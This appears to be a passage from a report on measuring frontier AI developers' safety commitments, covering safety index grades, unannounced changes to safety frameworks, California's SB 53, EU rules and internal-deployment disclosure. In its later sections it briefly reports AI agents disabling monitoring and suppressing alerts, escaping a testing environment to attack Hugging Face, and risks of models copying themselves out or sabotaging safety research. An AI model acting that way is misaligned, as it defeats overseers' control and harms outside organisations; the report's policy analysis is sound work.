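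The existential safety domain is the clearest test of how much these priorities affect the results, because the institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. The numerical domain scores are not public, but each letter grade limits the score to a range. Leaving out existential safety would raise Anthropic to between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-, and OpenAI to a C+. The order would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might swap places. The institute's interest in extreme risks therefore lowers the grades but has little effect on the ranking. This calculation can't show whether a different panel would have graded the other five domains differently.

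### Disclosure, conduct and test results in one grade

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. They combine what companies disclose with what they have done and how their models behave in tests. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment, partly because their models do fairly well on benchmarks and the companies publish almost nothing about dangerous capabilities. Their overall D- doesn't convey either fact.

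Reading the domain grades separately helps, but single domains also mix different kinds of evidence. The governance grade, for example, covers both a company's whistleblowing policy and its treatment of whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute also concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which means much of the evidence on conduct comes from the companies' own disclosures.

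The evidence for a single company sometimes covers different models. For xAI, the risk assessment domain covers Grok 4.1, the fine-tuning indicator covers Grok 4.2 and the benchmark results are for Grok 4.3.

Test results depend less on what a company chooses to publish, but reviewers can only use them if the figures are right. The evidence lists Gemini's average AIR-Bench score as 0.77, but its scores in the benchmark's four categories range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

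## Counting changes that developers do not announce

A company can rewrite its safety framework soon after somebody scores it, and the score then describes promises the company no longer makes. The company's own summary of the revision may not reveal how much has changed, so outsiders sometimes compare the two versions themselves. One such comparison, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, found that Anthropic's 2024 revision covered security but no longer "containment", which had included the risk of a model copying itself out of the company's control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, in its AI Policy Watchtower. In September 2026, Zhu turned such comparisons into a measurement called the silent revision rate, which is the share of material changes to a framework that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision.

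### Tracing a commitment between versions

Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and anything the companies published about their revisions. Seven companies had released at least two versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full.

The unit of analysis is a commitment, meaning any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly. For each commitment in the older version, the coder looks for the passage in the newer version that governs the same thing. The coder then records whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened. The coder then searches the newer version for commitments with no predecessor. This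 process identified 710 commitments across the twelve pairs.

A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list was introduced by "including", because such a list defines what the commitment covers, but not if it was introduced by "for example".

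The coder then compares each material change with the company's account of the revision, which may be a changelog, a blog post or a redline (a copy of the document with every edit marked). A change is *announced* if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is *partially announced* if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change, and *silent* otherwise.

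Microsoft announced one change only partly. It used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader learns that the interval changed but not that it doubled.

There are two versions of the rate, because partial announcements could count either way:

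strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

M is the number of material changes, S the number that are silent and P the number that are partially announced. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework and published a changelog with twelve items. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 partially announced and 10 silent:

strict rate = (10 + 14) / 42 = 57%

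lenient rate = 10 / 42 = 24%

With only 42 changes, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 42–71% for the strict rate and 13–39% for the lenient one.

One of the announced changes lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported this the next day, and safety experts disagreed about the revised policy. A footnote contains one of the unannounced changes. If a model is below OpenAI's "High" threshold, its fine-tuned or compressed versions will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

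### An announced change and a silent one

| | Meta, version 1.1 to version 2 | OpenAI, beta to version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier text | If a model reaches the "high" risk threshold, "we will not release the frontier AI externally" | OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" |
| Later text | "We will not deploy the model externally unless we have strong additional evidence" that the mitigations are robust | A clause leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion |
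| Company's account | "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations'" | None of the twelve items covers it |
| Code | Announced | Silent |

Meta's change is arguably the more serious of the two, since it concerns whether the company may release a dangerous model. But Meta stated the change plainly, which lowers its silent revision rate. The rate gives every material change the same weight and measures how well a company describes its revision. A company could abandon most of its promises and still score 0%, as long as it listed the ones it dropped.

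### How much went unannounced

The companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight revisions contain 392 material changes. The third row's results on direction cover all twelve.

| Finding | Share | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material changes that are silent, strict reading | 64% | 252 of 392 | 59–69% |
| Material changes that are silent, lenient reading | 30% | 118 of 392 | 26–35% |
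| Traced changes that weaken, remove or relocate a commitment | 75% | 230 of 306 | 70–80% |
| Weakened, removed or relocated commitments that are silent (strict) | 70% | 130 of 187 | 63–76% |
| Strengthened commitments that are silent (strict) | 52% | 28 of 54 | 39–65% |

The last two intervals come from applying Zhu's formula to the published counts. Strict rates for individual revisions range from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest to 86% for Microsoft's, which made 21 material changes and had a changelog of six items.

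The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that Zhu counts. If they are included, about 48% of all material changes weaken, remove or relocate a commitment. Companies mostly loosened the commitments they revised, but they also made many new ones. Whether a framework became weaker overall depends on how much the new commitments are worth, which Zhu doesn't try to measure.

The overall silent revision rate also excludes xAI, because the company published no account of any of its four revisions, in which Zhu finds 88 material changes. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. It seems odd that a company can avoid being counted by explaining nothing, so the overall rate is best read alongside xAI's case. The rate also excludes Anthropic's five redlined revisions, which would lower it because a redline shows every edit.

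In its December 2025 framework, xAI made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The June 2026 version has no such number and refers instead to "systemic risk acceptance criteria". The old threshold was lenient, since a model could have lied almost half the time and still passed, but an outsider could have checked whether a model met it.

Google DeepMind also made one of its AI research thresholds vaguer. The threshold concerned progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but the next version compares progress only with "historical rates". The next version also covers only models that have already been used for such acceleration, whereas the earlier one covered models that *could* be. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu codes this change as partially announced, so it doesn't count as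 silent on the lenient reading, even though the announcement could mislead readers.

Longer accounts don't seem to help much. Across the eight revisions, companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates (rank correlation −0.58), while the correlation with word count was weaker (−0.24). Prose announcements omitted 70% of changes and itemised changelogs omitted 61%, but with so few revisions this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

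### Anthropic's policy from version 2.2 to version 3.0

The largest revision in the study is also the most controversial. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) paired capability thresholds with the safeguards they would require. Anthropic promised that if it lacked the required security for a model, it would pause training any model at least as capable until that security was in place. It also promised to delete the model's weights if it could not reduce the risk any other way. However, a footnote allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

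Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped both promises. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it now only recommends much stronger security against model weight theft. The company promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate research. One is when it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make that argument and it needs to catch up with their safeguards.

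The new policy also adds obligations. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it is going ahead. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had been slow to act, as policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the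 most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

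Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, largely accept this reasoning. They point out that the company did not lower any existing safeguard and that the old footnote already made its promises conditional. But they note that Anthropic's plans for future safeguards used to start from strong ones, which it could lower if competitors did less, and now start from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. They worry most about the loss of the pause commitment, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and regulators far more than a report in which the company calls the risk too high but justifies the release.

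According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter, director of the model-testing organisation METR, liked the emphasis on transparent risk reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without setting off an alarm.

Anthropic was open about the biggest change, the end of the promised pause, which Zhu codes as announced. But of the revision's 86 material changes, only 28 were announced, while 31 were partially announced and 27 were silent. The rate of unannounced changes is 67% (57–76%) under the strict measure, which includes partially announced changes, and 31% (23–42%) under the lenient measure, which counts only silent ones.

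One silent change removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.2 the list had one entry, for advanced cyberattacks. Another silent change moved commitments on security audits out of the policy. Anthropic's separate compliance document has a more general statement about testing and independent review, but the company doesn't connect the two in its account. Williams and Freund also noticed that radiological and nuclear weapons had disappeared from the policy without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

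In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The changelog entry for version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that promise. Its two sentences describe the update as a comprehensive rewrite and link to the announcement. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark almost every line, so a list of the changed commitments would probably have been more useful.

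Even small revisions can be hard to follow without a redline. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described version 3.1, from April 2026, as containing two clarifications that did not significantly change the policy, plus smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu finds five material changes, four that weakened a commitment and one that added a new commitment. The redline marked all five, but the company's prose description left out one and mentioned another without saying whether it strengthened or weakened the policy.

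### How far to trust the codes

Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the results and made the final decisions. A Claude model helped with the first coding of all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after checking 45 of them and changing one. In later checks, Claude models repeated the full coding three times, recoded 249 disputed commitments without seeing the earlier codes, and coded a sample of 50 as second coders. No other person coded anything independently, which Zhu calls the study's most consequential limitation.

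Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Its two strict rates, 56% and 67%, are close to the overall figure, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Adding a model from another developer would still have been an easy precaution.

The second coders agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.94. Alpha was only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 minimum Krippendorff sets for even tentative conclusions. In nearly all of these disagreements, one coder chose "announced" and the other "partially announced".

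The strict rate still seems fairly robust. On the same sample, the second coders' codes give strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% for Zhu's. The lenient rate depends more on how the coder applies the rules. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed commitments, largely because many changes were recoded from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, since it treats those two codes alike.

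Both rates also depend on whether the unit counted is a commitment or a section. If one changelog line covers a whole section, splitting that section into more commitments can increase the number of silent changes counted. Zhu also counts changed sections instead of changed commitments, treating a section as announced if any change in it was announced. The strict rate is then 49% and the lenient rate 20%.

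The finding that companies are quieter about weakening their commitments is less secure. On the lenient reading, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings are silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). The gap of 70% to 52% therefore comes almost entirely from partial announcements, on which the coders agreed least. Zhu's test for that gap (p = 0.022) also treats every change as independent, although the same account covers all the changes in a revision. The pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven contain four or fewer strengthened commitments. The pattern is plausible, but independent human coders need to confirm it.

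Deciding whether a commitment became weaker can also be hard. Zhu codes Anthropic's 2024 revision as silently replacing a promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". But Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 still promised to pause training in some circumstances, and Williams and Freund treat the pause commitment as lasting until version 3.0.

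### Silence and concealment

Zhu found these silent changes by comparing documents that the companies had published, and anyone else with enough time could do the same. The rate shows how much a reader would miss by relying on the company's summary, but not why the company left something out.

Companies also fail to mention many changes that would make them look good. On the strict reading, about half of the strengthened commitments and 62% of the new ones are unannounced. This suggests oversight more than concealment, because a company trying to hide its retreats would have good reason to advertise its improvements. The people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments that changed. Zhu compares this to "structural secrecy", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the *Challenger* disaster, in which specialisation prevented anyone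 at NASA from seeing the full picture.

Structural secrecy doesn't explain why developers would leave weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings. To explain that, Zhu uses research on organisations that behave differently internally from how they present themselves to outsiders. Zhu doesn't infer intent, because staff may be more enthusiastic about the measures they are adding. If the difference between weakenings and strengthenings turns out to be an artefact of the coding, the second theory will have nothing to explain.

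Replacing a file without changing its version number comes closer to hiding a change. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of which only corrected things like links or typos. In March 2025, however, Meta replaced its framework with a text that no longer covered models that only match the most advanced ones. It kept the version number at 1.1, so two people could have held different policies with the same label. Meta's motive is unclear, since this could have been a careless correction.

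Nobody has calculated the same rate for other regulated documents, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, which goes further than California and European Union laws that require them to explain revisions. In the meantime, researchers can state which version of a framework they scored and score it again when the developer revises it.

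## Disclosure laws as checklists: California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, works much like a checklist. It lists the topics a developer must cover but lets the developer decide most of the answers. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework, whereas a developer that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks its reputation. Under the European Union's equivalent, developers give fuller answers to a regulator, but the public sees less.

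### What SB 53 requires

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

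A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. The act covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. It doesn't set capability thresholds or require particular safeguards.

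Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model no later than its release. Smaller developers must include seven basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

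Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike STREAM, the act does not provide for an independent third party to see the withheld details.

A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A smaller company must publish a transparency report, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the smaller company faces no fine under the act if it doesn't publish one.

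### What the European Union keeps out of public view

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes these providers as a small number of companies with the most advanced models. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies can choose another way, and signing the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

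Signatories give their full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries.

| Information | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Full text to the AI Office, summary to the public where necessary |
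| Report on a new model | Public, with redactions | Full text to the AI Office, summary to the public where necessary |
| Risks from internal use | Approach described in the public framework, assessments summarised confidentially for the state | Internal use described in the model report |
| Serious incidents | Confidential report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Report to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

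An outside scorer could therefore give a company a low mark for not publishing something that the AI Office has read in full. The AI Office can also check the company's answers more thoroughly than an outside scorer can. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's enforcement powers, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

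### Five duties as checklist items

The table turns five of SB 53's duties into checklist items. The sentences in the last column are invented, and no court seems to have decided whether wording like this is enough to meet the duties.

| Duty | What an outsider can check | What only a regulator could check | Vague sentence that would probably comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on the ten topics | Whether each topic appears | Whether the described practices exist | "We involve third parties in risk assessment where appropriate." |
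| Summarise risk assessments by a model's release | The date and the presence of each summary | Whether the summaries match the full assessments | "We assessed the model under our framework and found the risk acceptable." |
| Publish and justify material changes within 30 days | The differences between versions and the stated reason | When the company adopted the change, and its actual reasons | "We updated our framework to reflect best practice." |
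| Comply with the framework | Promises with a visible result, such as a published report | Internal tests, safeguards and decisions | "The safety team may recommend further safeguards." |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing | Whether the summaries arrive, and what they leave out | "Our latest assessment found no significant change in risk." |

A binary scorer could give the first three sentences full marks, because these items depend on what the company publishes. The fourth sentence, however, protects the company, because nobody can break a promise that the safety team "may" do something.

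The item on changes is also weaker than it looks. The company has to justify a modification but doesn't have to list everything it altered, so many of the unannounced changes that Zhu counted could continue legally. It has 30 days from the modification to publish the new version, but outsiders may not be able to tell when the modification was made. Until the new version appears, they may be scoring a policy that the company has already replaced.

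Even the regulator's column depends on the regulator being able to get the documents. SB 53 provides for no routine inspections, though California's attorney general can issue subpoenas. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

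### Models used inside the company

Developers increasingly use their own models to write code, generate training data and run experiments. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company makes a model available to others, so models used only inside the company don't need one. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose 15 questions to fill this gap. The questions cover any model that does work affecting the developer's own research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too.

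The questions fall into four groups:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research ability, and what share of the company's computing power for running models they use.
- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process an expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** which safeguards are in place, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests of misaligned behaviour.
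- **Governance:** who has access, which uses are prohibited, which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond.

Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that they think offer a large benefit with little burden. The questions cover which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how far its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews and how the review is done.

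Suppose a framework contains the sentence "We apply human oversight to internal use in proportion to risk." This arguably covers the SB 53 topic of managing risk from internal use, but it answers none of the four questions. The sentence "An expert reviews every change to our training process before it takes effect" would answer most of the last question and give a regulator something definite to check.

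Companies already publish some information of this kind. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed a 24-hour period of alignment testing before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Other details are riskier to publish, because a precise account of a monitoring system could help a person or a misaligned model evade it, and disclosing a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research could push competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that, every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, companies publish a general report and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

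California already requires confidential reporting on roughly that schedule. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The act exempts these summaries from public records requests and limits access to officials with a specific need to know. It doesn't specify which facts about internal use a summary must contain. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents, but the act doesn't provide for a similar report on the internal-use summaries.

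Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since the summaries may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. But the public can't even see whether a company filed one. Publishing each company's filing dates would reveal hardly anything sensitive and would let outsiders score the item.

Recent events suggest that the choice of priority questions is too lenient. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California notes in its lawsuit that OpenAI found in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company could truthfully list its monitors among its safeguards even if its models could turn them off. The question most likely to expose this is how the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards, which is among the 15 questions but not the four priorities.

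Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers. They point to a 2026 exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Such access offers a better check than a written report alone.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

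*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law, called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it.

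The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

Nolan reports a public accusation rather than a formal filing, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published documents, because it depends on what the framework meant and whether the proxy tests were good enough. The framework's meaning matters because the act excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to comply with the framework. OpenAI's good faith might therefore not be a complete defence if a court rejected its interpretation.

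The safety report may also have triggered the rule on changes. OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days if its explanation materially changed the conditions for using the safeguards, but had nothing further to publish if the explanation only clarified the framework.

### Lawsuits, but no finding of a breach

As of mid-November 2026, no court or regulator seems to have found a developer in breach of SB 53. However, California has sued OpenAI over a different incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. In the suit, filed on 16 November, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies.

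The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court-ordered changes and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they were not necessarily attacks on outsiders. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

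Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same unfair competition law as the state's case.

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in SB 53's incident reporting. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack that injures nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for behaviour that could breach another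 organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

### Enforceable promises or cautious ones?

The case for SB 53 is that it requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish and lets covered employees report violations to the attorney general with protection from retaliation. Charnock and colleagues also argue that a written record gives developers little incentive to mislead, since regulators can return to it if a claim proves false.

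However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A company that replaces "will" with "may" has less to comply with, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

The size of the fine weakens both arguments. If a company has a probability b of breaking a promise, and the state has a probability d of proving it, the expected penalty is

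E = b × d × F

where F is the fine. With a b of 10%, a d of 50% and the maximum F of $1 million, the expected penalty is $50,000. These probabilities are invented, but even the full $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Repeated violations could add up, but a single fine gives a company little reason to keep an expensive promise, and equally little reason to soften one.

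Wider litigation probably matters more. California is using OpenAI's public safety assurances as evidence that the company misled people, and the state wants it to give up profits. That complaint would give a lawyer good reason to remove definite statements from the next framework.

There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Within six months of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training and xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty. Both changes fit the theory that the law makes companies cautious about what they commit to, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and companies were already weakening their commitments before then. Nobody seems to have compared the wording of frameworks before and after the law took effect while accounting for the earlier trend.

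SB 53 therefore looks better at protecting specific promises companies have already made than at producing new ones. It does legally require large developers to have a framework, which the voluntary Seoul commitments could not do. A required set of factual questions, such as those proposed by Charnock and colleagues, would make vagueness harder, because a company that didn't want to give a figure would have to leave a visible gap.

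### New York, Illinois and outside audits

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules on internal use. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers must cover the risk from internal use in their frameworks and send the state confidential summaries every quarter. The act also requires developers to register, starting in November 2026. Under both the California and New York disclosure rules, a regulator who receives only a company's summary has little to compare it with. Illinois's SB 315 addresses this weakness by requiring audits.

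California took a step in the same direction in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws. One creates a framework for independent audits of compliance with state law, and the other creates a registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence. The provisions it describes set up a system for audits but do not clearly require every frontier developer to undergo one, despite the headline. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company follows its own framework and whether its summaries match the full assessments, which scorers working from public documents cannot do.

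## Checklists in corporate reporting, and where they fit or fail for AI

Compulsory disclosure and outside audits are new to frontier AI developers but familiar to most large companies. Accounting researchers have scored annual reports against checklists since at least 1961, and investors and campaigners now use similar checklists for climate change and digital rights. Their experience gives some idea of what a score can achieve and shows which conditions the method depends on, several of which frontier AI lacks.

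### The disclosure index

A disclosure index is a list of items that a researcher looks for in each company's report. Hassan and Marston (2019), in *Corporate Financial Disclosure Measurement in the Empirical Accounting Literature*, reviewed 280 studies that measured financial disclosure by this and other methods. They point out that researchers can observe only particular disclosures, not disclosure in general, and that no single theory determines which ones matter. Choosing the items is therefore a key issue.

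Researchers have mostly taken checklist items from earlier studies and from people who use annual reports. According to the *Annotated bibliography on pioneering disclosure index studies*, Cerf scored 527 US companies on 31 weighted items in 1961. The *Annotated bibliography on confirmatory disclosure index studies* describes Cooke's 1989 study, which scored the 1985 annual reports of 90 Swedish companies on 224 unweighted items from the literature. It also lists a study in which the researchers drew on a questionnaire sent to 120 financial analysts for their 48 weighted items.

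Many researchers leave items unweighted because any set of weights favours some readers over others. A bank deciding on a loan and a shareholder deciding whether to sell may care about different items. Weights also add a subjective step that other researchers may find hard to replicate. They often make little difference in a long list, because companies that disclose one item tend to disclose others. If 224 equally variable items had an average correlation of 0.1 with one another and half of them counted double, the weighted and unweighted totals would still correlate at above 0.99. Chow and Wong-Boren scored 52 Mexican companies with and without weights in 1987 and reported that larger companies disclosed more.

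To avoid penalising a company for items that don't apply to it, researchers usually remove them from the denominator:

I = d / a

I is the company's score, d is the number of applicable items it disclosed, and a is the number of items that apply to it. Suppose a checklist has ten items and two companies each disclose six. All ten items apply to company A, but only eight apply to company B because it has no pension scheme and no foreign subsidiaries.

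| Treatment of inapplicable items | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 60% | 60% |
| Remove them | 60% | 75% |
| Give automatic credit | 60% | 80% |

The last row follows the method Wang and colleagues used on watermarking for companies that make no audio or images. Removing items that don't apply is fairer, but the scorer has to know that they don't. If company B did have foreign subsidiaries but failed to mention them, nine items would apply and its score should be 67%, so it would have gained eight points by leaving them out. A careful scorer reads the whole report before deciding, because a foreign business usually shows up elsewhere in the accounts.

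It's less clear what a high score is worth. Botosan (1997), in *Disclosure Level and the Cost of Capital*, scored the voluntary disclosures in 122 manufacturers' 1990 annual reports and compared the scores with each company's cost of equity, the return investors require on its shares. Among companies that few analysts followed, a one-unit higher score was associated with a cost of equity about 0.28 percentage points lower, after controlling for size and market risk. She found no such link among companies with many analysts, perhaps because a score based on annual reports misses what those companies communicate in other ways. *A Re-examination of the Cost of Capital Benefits from Higher Quality Disclosure* (2015) reported that the links between measures of disclosure quality, including a scorecard like hers, and the costs of equity and debt weakened considerably or disappeared. Accounting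 researchers can at least test their scores against estimates of the cost of capital, but AI safety has no comparable outcome.

### Climate reporting and digital rights

In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) recommended eleven disclosures on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Until then, companies had reported on climate in inconsistent formats and language, according to *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The recommendations gave companies a common vocabulary, and standard-setters later built them into mandatory international standards. A scorer can check a report for each disclosure, but many concern process. A company can describe how its board oversees climate risk without cutting its emissions. Similarly, an AI developer can describe a safety committee that has no power.

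CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends companies a climate questionnaire and grades the answers from A to D−. *Chitchat with AI* (Hang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied responses from thousands of companies between 2010 and 2020. CDP's questions changed over those years, so the researchers wrote a master rubric and had a language model score the written answers against it. They also gave each company a percentile within each year. Percentiles adjust for a questionnaire that gets harder, but they can't show whether companies as a group improved. A single rubric could also make editions of the Transparency Index easier to compare.

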